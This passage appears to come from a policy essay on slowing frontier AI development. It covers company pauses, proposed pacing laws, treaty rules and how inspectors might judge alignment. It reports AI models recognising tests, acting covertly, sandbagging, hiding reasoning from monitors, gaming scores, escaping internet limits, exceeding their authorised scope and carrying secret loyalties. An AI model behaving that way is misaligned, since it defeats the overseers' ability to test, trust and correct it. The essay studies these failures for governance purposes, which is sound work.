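A profitable company could probably absorb the taxes in these experiments, at least with the better methods. But the experiments measured only the tax for making present models refuse bad requests and think legibly. Nobody can measure the tax on an aligned superintelligence until there is a design for one.

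### How much a six-week delay matters

For a company near the front of a race, the delay may hurt more than the other drawbacks. The length of the tasks that AI can complete by itself has been doubling about every four months, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. If a company waited six weeks while a rival continued at that pace, the tasks that the rival's AI could complete would become about 27% longer, from 12 hours of human work to a little over 15, for example. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, they would become about 15% longer.

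However, a company that postpones only the first stage of training for its next model can keep improving and selling the models it already has. Progress also comes in jumps as new models are released, so a delay between two of the rival's releases may not put the company behind at first, while a delay that spans a major release may put it behind by far more than 27%. Handling tasks that are 27% longer also does not mean having 27% more revenue or military power.

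The calculation also holds the rival's pace fixed. If both companies later advance at the same rate, the one that waited stays six weeks behind. The gap may widen if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. It may close if the six weeks of safety work prevent an accident that would have forced a longer delay.

These numbers matter because leads are short. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks alone, but none of it if its rivals waited too.

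### What companies have done

Anthropic has followed this logic in its own pledges. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's level of safety likewise depends on the size of its lead.

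By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told CNN that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal (Quartz, 2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the company's offer to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never would. An aligned-only agreement is an attempt to meet the condition that every rival take part.

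OpenAI has stopped work several times, usually after something had gone wrong. In August it said it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios. In September it announced a wider pause on work with its most capable models after an agent in training had got around the limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. These expensive decisions show that a leading company will sometimes give up speed. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product and a legal risk, so OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to stop as well as safety reasons.

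After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. His other reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he argued that an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the danger.

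His September essay proposes three steps and links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI soon did the same.

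These embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access the companies promised. Even a company with nothing shameful to hide has trade secrets, and sharing them is expensive and annoying.

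On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says that it calls for steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. NDTV Profit reported that the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Because signing required little of the companies, it is weak evidence of what they would do if complying meant losing a lead.

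Anthropic then made a larger sacrifice. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining, the first stage, will start in January 2027 at the earliest instead of November 2026, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before it began. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others will join them, including leaders of capabilities research. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable.

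Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November, as Tech Trenches points out, and the company itself decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The blog still considers the delay real because Anthropic had already mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Meanwhile, it kept releasing new models, including two on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution, though they evidently did not punish the company for the delay.

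Google did not follow. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases alone do not show that Google neglected safety, but a company that slows down by itself cannot count on others to do the same.

Developers have also shown signs of cooperation. In November, Pachocki published figures on the progress of OpenAI's models and suggested common limits that each company would cross only once it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures, though laboratories rarely share such data. The measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It doesn't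 account for reinforcement learning, so a company could make a model much more capable without getting closer to the limit.

### Why Amodei wants a law

Amodei no longer thinks that good examples are enough. He argues that a single careless company could endanger the public, so safety rules should bind every frontier developer, as they do in aviation and medicine. Some of the coordination he wants would also be legally difficult for competitors to arrange without government support. His essay of 30 November sets out five principles for an American law, which Diario TI summarises:

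- Companies would assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as loss of control, and regulators could block a training run, internal use or a release.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
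- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable new model to advance the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study each model before it helped make a stronger one.

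The last principle comes close to an aligned-only agreement written into national law. It sets no permanent ceiling, and Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power. He would leave the numbers for the thresholds to an expert agency. How much the rule restrained developers would depend almost entirely on what that agency accepted as a matching improvement in safety, and therefore on whether its tests were reliable.

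A law also makes waiting less of a competitive disadvantage. A company that waits 60 days alone gives its rivals 60 days to gain on it. If a law makes them all wait, the delay still costs money and postpones useful products, but it doesn't put a company behind rivals that the law also covers. This could explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while asking for 60 to 90 for everyone.

AI may advance too quickly for such a law to pass in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree-creature who needs a day to say hello. Wiblin thinks California could act before Congress does. Its government has recommended powers to order the shutdown of a model in an emergency, to place evaluators in every major AI company and to cap the computing power companies use for AI research done by AI. As of early December, these were only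 recommendations to a legislature due to return on 7 December, although the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had pledged to follow them through.

### Objections to pacing

Some critics think the proposals serve the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that firms with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He added that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Amodei responds to the first complaint that the law would apply only to frontier companies. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply, and states to be free to impose stricter rules. An incumbent seeking protection would be unlikely to request either provision.

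That answer protects companies only while they stay small, because a newcomer would face the full cost of audits and evaluators just as it caught up with the leading companies. A waiting period that applies to every company also tends to preserve their ranking at the time it begins. But a rule that exempted the companies close behind the leader would miss those most tempted to skimp on safety. The complaint about officials is harder to answer, because a regulator with the power to block training runs can use it to favour friends.

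Other critics say slowing American development would let China take the lead. Freedom Bunker sarcastically predicts that China will adopt the same speed limit. In reply, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres, so that Chinese developers slow down too. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to restrain China, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

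In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of the waiting period using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. If China did not slow down, a 126-day delay would use up roughly a third of a 12-month lead or two-thirds of a 6-month one, which the United States could bear once but not many times.

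The same estimate supports the opposite complaint, that pacing does too little. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but 126 days is about a third of a year. The delay is short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. But Gould and Bostock modelled only the waiting period. The capability thresholds could delay companies for much longer if the agency set them strictly.

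Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is far too short for that, so he wants an early pause in AI research and development to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China insisted on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Congressman Greg Casar would go further with a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban superintelligence permanently, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

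Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. Mowshowitz says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why he is confident about safety or how he would discover that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. A universal agreement would address the fear of authoritarian states, but Amodei's other two reasons to build would remain.

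## Could inspectors tell an aligned system from an unaligned one?

Amodei's proposed law would let developers pass each capability threshold once their safety measures had improved to match, so somebody would have to judge whether the measures had improved enough. An aligned-only agreement would give international inspectors much the same task. Arms inspectors usually have an easier one. For example, rival inspectors who look into the same silo will agree on whether it holds a missile. Alignment is harder to inspect because it depends on how a system would behave, including in situations that have never come up. The most important of these is one in which the system could successfully take control from people, and nobody can safely create that situation to see what the system does.

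An AI, unlike a missile, may act differently when it recognises an inspection. A developer can also retrain a system the day after inspectors approve it. Inspectors could detect this by taking a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the model's parameters and checking it again later. But a model with the same parameters can behave differently if it has new tools or a longer memory, or if a thousand copies work together.

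AI inspections are also riskier for the inspected party than missile inspections. A country can show a rival its missile without handing it over, but some of the most informative tests of an AI require access to its parameters, and anyone who copied those would have the whole system.

### Behavioural tests

The most common tests place a model in an invented situation where it could gain something by lying or breaking a rule, and record what it does. These tests do find faults, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a fault found this way. But if a model never deceives anyone during testing, it may be aligned, the examiners may not have tried the right situation, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

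In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained models to reason about a written rule against covert actions before they acted. Covert actions included lying and secretly underperforming. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened that belief and more common when they weakened it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

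A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly distort their results. Suppose a model acts covertly in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, examiners will measure a rate of 1%. If its successor recognises 98% of them, examiners will measure 0.1% and may report a tenfold improvement, even though the new model still acts covertly in 5% of the situations it takes to be real.

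Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave several models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating or training them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

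Inspectors can make tests more realistic, which should help as long as people are better than the model at spotting a fake. To test a superintelligence this way, they would have to invent a world that it could not tell from the real one, even though it would be far cleverer than they are. They could instead watch the system in real use and give it more responsibility step by step. A good record would show how it behaves with the power it has had so far, but it would be weaker evidence of how the system would behave once people could no longer take that power back.

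### Written reasoning and internal activity

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can sometimes catch a bad plan before the model carries it out, but the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%.

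Using a hint is easy, though, and a model can do it without writing anything down. A long, complicated plan is harder to carry out without written reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). If they are right, written reasoning is most informative about the kind of misconduct inspectors should fear most, at least while models need to write out their reasoning on hard problems.

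That advantage seems to be shrinking. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra almost three months earlier. A superintelligence might not need notes for tasks that present models can only do with them, or it might write notes that no human could understand.

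Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each word. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that uses those numbers to separate, for instance, honest answers from deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered the method too weak to be a robust defence.

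Unlike behavioural tests, probes can reveal deception even when the answer looks fine. But researchers have to fit them to deception they already know about. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would represent deception the way today's models do, or whether a probe fitted to today's models' lies would recognise a superintelligence's.

The level of access inspectors have makes a large difference. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Evaluators embedded in a company might get the fuller access, but a government may be reluctant to give it to inspectors from a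 rival state.

### Can AI do the inspecting?

The best reason for optimism is that AI systems can increasingly do this work. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave the same hidden-objective problem to an AI investigator. It found the answer in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Human experts did better, but an inspectorate could run the AI investigator thousands of times.

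In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways a weak model could train a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the performance gap between the two models it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week, and the Claude agents closed 97% in five more days at a cost of about $18,000. The best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model, and some agents tried to game the score. Even so, the experiment shows that AI can make quick progress on an alignment problem when a computer can score the results.

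Alignment is hard to mark in this way for the same reasons it is hard to inspect. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts that this help will keep pace with how fast AI could improve pretraining. Inspectors would need to trust the AI that helped them. A superintelligence might be able to deceive a weaker assistant as easily as it deceives people, and a strong assistant would itself need inspecting.

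### Safety cases

Developers can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and railway operators have written safety cases for decades. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could make.

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It could cause one if nothing stopped it, but the controls around it are strong enough.
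- It could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

For present systems, developers can rely mostly on arguments from inability and control. The inability argument fails for a superintelligence almost by definition, and control arguments weaken as the system becomes better than its guards at finding gaps in their defences. The remaining arguments rest on the system's trustworthiness, which the inspectors were trying to establish in the first place, or on the judgement of AI advisers. A developer might build a chain of advisers, with each generation of AI checking a slightly more capable one. If each of ten generations had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving its successor, the chance of at least one mistake would be almost 10%.

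A safety case is still useful to a treaty body because it forces the developer to state its assumptions, and a reviewer can then challenge the weakest. Pachocki wants frontier developers to agree on norms for this kind of adversarial review, which they would carry out before first using a new model. But a reviewer who finds no flaw in an argument about a superintelligence may have missed one.

### Two bad systems among 88

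Suppose developers submit 100 systems for approval, and 10 of them are unaligned. The test catches 80% of the unaligned systems and wrongly fails 5% of the aligned ones. Inspectors therefore reject 8 unaligned systems and 4 or 5 aligned ones. They approve about 88 systems, 2 of which are unaligned.

An approved system has about a 2% chance of being unaligned. Many products could have that defect rate because a manufacturer can recall the faulty ones and pay compensation, but an unaligned superintelligence might resist recall. Whether one such system would cause a catastrophe depends on whether the 86 aligned ones could contain it, as Pachocki hopes. If they could not, the test would have failed at its only important job, even though it classified about 94% of the systems correctly.

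The result also depends on how many systems are unaligned. If 50 were unaligned and the test was equally good, 10 of them would pass along with 47 or 48 aligned ones, so more than one approval in six would be a mistake. A country in a hurry, using methods that nobody understands well, might be closer to this case.

A second test of the same quality would let through only 20% of the 2 remaining systems, or 0.4 on average, if its errors were independent of the first test's. But if those 2 systems passed because they recognised that they were being tested, they may well recognise the second test too. Allowing repeated attempts would make testing less effective. If a developer makes small changes after each failure, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, an unaligned system has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Treaty rules on resubmission could therefore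 matter as much as the quality of the test.

The 80% and 5% figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for superintelligence. To measure how often a test catches unaligned systems, researchers need systems they already know are unaligned. They can create these from present models, as Marks and colleagues did, although a deliberately planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 unaligned systems, they would have to try it on about 3,000 of them without a miss. Nobody could safely build 3,000 unaligned superintelligences. Inspectors would have to assume that error rates measured on weaker systems still applied, and the main worry is that they would not.

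### OpenAI's perplexity limits

Because alignment is so hard to measure, most proposals measure something else. OpenAI has moved in this direction since 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* suggested an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit the most powerful systems and test whether they met safety standards. The same essay called making a superintelligence safe an open research question, so the inspectors would have had no proven standard to apply. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), in which Pachocki published the company's figures, proposes measuring capability first.

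Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. The third column of this table converts OpenAI's scores back into a typical value of p, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

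| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New capabilities that he cannot predict |

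Developers would have to reach a milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the monitors that read written reasoning, before they passed an agreed score. Such a limit has the advantage that any two people who run the same model on the same text with the same software should get the same score. Microsoft has shown that rivals can run the same test. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The two companies also divide text into tokens in the same way, so their scores are directly comparable.

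Models from different developers are usually hard to compare. In a passage that Mint's *Explained* quotes, Pachocki admits that developers train and test their models on different data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte, which measures prediction per byte of text and so does not depend on how each model splits text into tokens. Companies would still need a common test text that none of their models had seen in training.

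The defect Kaplan raised, that the score ignores reinforcement learning, is more serious. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Its models improved enormously in that time because OpenAI taught them to reason at length and trained them further by reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have permitted nearly all of that progress. This is why Pachocki and Altman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

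Pachocki also admits that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Even a perfect reader couldn't predict everything that comes next in a text. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while a much smaller improvement, from 0.70 to 0.65, would remove half of it. Small improvements in the score could therefore hide larger and larger jumps in ability at the stage when the limit mattered most.

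Unlike most test-takers, a developer that wants to keep training under this rule would benefit from a bad score, so inspectors would have to make sure that it was testing its best model, and testing it properly. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's own figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot check.

Inspectors could use even a perfect perplexity score only to decide when to check whether a system was aligned, not to determine whether it was. Someone would still have to define enough progress in monitoring. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he also set no first limit and no date.

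Existing company thresholds have similar gaps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that makes a "generational improvement" in models five times faster than before and sustains that pace for several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement in measurable terms or said how many months count as "several". The same policy lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. If a treaty had a similar clause, one party's violation would release all the others from their obligations.

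Altman and Brockman want to limit how much smarter than people AI can become, because they think even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limit would rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. On this view, inspecting systems only for alignment would be the wrong test, or at least an insufficient one. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitoring and alignment to be the limiting factors in the near term but thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be.

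### Bans, and the conditions for lifting them

Sanders and Casar's proposed permanent ban on superintelligence does not depend on alignment. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, and advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, but the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

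To enforce this ban, inspectors would have to decide what counts as superintelligence, but they would not have to examine a system's motives. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers only AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Someone could argue that the first definition already includes leading models because they match people on a broad range of tasks, while the second would include much less of today's AI.

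Both versions also cover any AI with sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity. This part addresses the danger most directly but is the hardest to test. A test can show that a system has an ability, but failing the test doesn't prove that the system lacks it, because the system may have deliberately underperformed. Schoen and colleagues found this kind of covert action in existing models. Inspectors enforcing a capability ban would therefore face a milder version of the same problem. They could at least check how much computing a developer had used, which a model cannot disguise by behaving well.

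The *Statement on Superintelligence* would leave the judgement to scientists and the public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published it in October 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Superintelligence ban*. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

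A broad scientific consensus has an advantage over any single test, because scientists can weigh every kind of evidence and change their minds when a method turns out to be unreliable. Anyone can also check roughly whether a consensus exists by asking the scientists. But the Statement does not define "broad". If 85% of alignment researchers thought a design was safe and 15% expected it to kill everybody, governments could disagree about whether the condition had been met. They might also disagree about whose scientists to ask, and many of those scientists would work for the companies that wanted permission. A consensus also can't be more reliable than the evidence behind it. If every researcher relied on tests that a superintelligence could recognise, they might all be wrong. Public support is easier to measure, but polls show whether people accept the risk, not how large it is.

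Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The treaty would halt dangerous progress "until AI development can proceed without these risks", namely human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. Until then, it would rely mainly on counting the arithmetic operations used in training. It would prohibit any training run that used more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level that about 30 models had already exceeded by 2025.

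MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes a procedure for ending the halt but no technical test. A technical body would update the limits and could test new models to do so. Fundamental changes would need the consensus of an executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, and the parties would hold a review conference every three years. In effect, either country could keep the halt in place until it was convinced that ending it was safe. This veto would protect a cautious government from a rival that declares its own system safe, but a country that was behind could also use it to stop the leader, with safety as an excuse.

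A limit on computing also becomes less accurate with time, because researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computing. The LessWrong critic cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of pretraining doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the three years between review conferences, the same amount of computing would become about 6 times as effective at the slow end of that range and 256 times as effective at the fast end. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that produces such gains and let the technical body adjust the limits between conferences, but they acknowledge that new methods could make the agreement less effective.

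| Rule | What inspectors would examine | How easy it is to check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned-only agreement | How a system would behave, including in new situations | Very hard | Nothing in principle, if "aligned" has an agreed meaning |
| OpenAI's perplexity limits | A prediction score, then progress in monitoring | The score is easy to check with a shared text; the milestone is undefined | Gains after pretraining, and alignment itself |
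| Sanders and Casar's ban | Whether a system exceeds people in most domains or could disempower them | Fairly hard, because a system may hide abilities | The difference between safe and unsafe superintelligence |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | The opinions of scientists and the public | Fairly easy, except in close cases | Errors that the scientists share |
| MIRI's draft | Mainly the computing used for training | Easiest for known facilities | Better methods, and systems that are safe despite their size |

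The rules that are easier to check would all forbid some safe systems, and those with fixed numbers may also permit some dangerous ones. A government that expects great benefits from superintelligence will care about the safe systems being forbidden, while one that fears extinction will care about the dangerous ones being permitted. Until there is a reliable test of alignment, a cautious government loses little by accepting a cruder rule, because a strict aligned-only agreement would forbid the same systems. But OpenAI, MIRI and the signatories of the Statement all envisage going further once it is safe, and somebody would then have to judge whether a system is aligned. Sanders and Casar avoid that judgement only because their ban has no end date.

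## If every system were aligned, would there still be a reason to race?

Suppose every superintelligence in the world passed a perfect test of alignment. The systems might still answer to different people, such as a company's directors, a country's military commanders or all of humanity, and an American system could still work against a Chinese one.

Governments would probably choose systems that answer to them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. States that gave less priority to power would then lose influence to those that gave it more, so competition might end in catastrophe even if every system did what its owner wanted. Companies take sides too. When OpenAI announced that its nonprofit parent would stay in control of the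 business, it also said it wanted "democratic AI" to win over "authoritarian AI". An agreement that required only alignment would still let governments build AI that serves their own interests and let companies take sides.

### What a decisive lead would require

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions for superintelligence to give its owner a decisive lead. AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could copy gradual progress or attack the project before the gap became large. The leader would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy the leader's cities can refuse its demands. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think a superintelligence might overcome deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that nothing could get through.

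Experts disagree about whether this is possible. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that such attacks could be thwarted by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal the winning technology so quickly that no lead would last.

Governments can race for a decisive lead without knowing whether one is possible. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI roughly as capable as humans. A government that thinks this way would not be much reassured by a promise that its rival's AI will be aligned with that rival.

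A competitor might even prefer its rival's machine to be unreliable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that people can use AI to carry out a plan for domination only if the AI is aligned enough to follow the plan. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other approaches could in principle avoid this.

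However, an unreliable superintelligence endangers the rival as well as its owner. Suppose a hostile government orders its machine to disarm a neighbour. An obedient machine always succeeds. An unreliable one succeeds 30% of the time, fails harmlessly 50% of the time, and escapes control and kills everyone 20% of the time. Count the harm of extinction as 1. If the neighbour considers conquest just as bad, the expected harm is 1 from the obedient machine and 0.5 from the unreliable one. If it considers conquest only a tenth as bad, the expected harms are 0.1 and 0.23. With these invented figures, the neighbour should fear the obedient machine more if it thinks conquest is more than about 29% as bad as extinction.

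Katzke and Futerman assume a state that cares most about its own survival would consider the two equally bad. Individuals may disagree. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race with the first atomic test.

### Obedient machines at home

A country's own citizens might also have reason to fear an obedient superintelligence. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight for him and officials to carry out his decisions, and they can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A leader could make a whole AI workforce loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into an AI that everyone else believed was serving the public. A few senior people could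 also keep for themselves a system with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson and colleagues consider the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and they think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

An AI with a secret loyalty may be perfectly aligned with the person who planted that loyalty. Inspectors would therefore have to find out whom a system really served, which even the developer's own government might not know. This would weaken any agreement between states, because a government could not be sure who would command the other side's AI systems in five years.

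Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

One objection is that plotters would rarely have such a system to themselves. The leading American companies are close enough in capability that other people would have comparable AI to expose or resist a plot. This is a good reason to expect coups to fail while competition is close, but a weaker one if one project pulls far ahead or an agreement restricts superintelligence to a handful of licensed developers. Sharing access with more parties also gives foreign spies more targets.

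### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this is a reason not to race, because a state would have to survive three dangers to benefit from winning.

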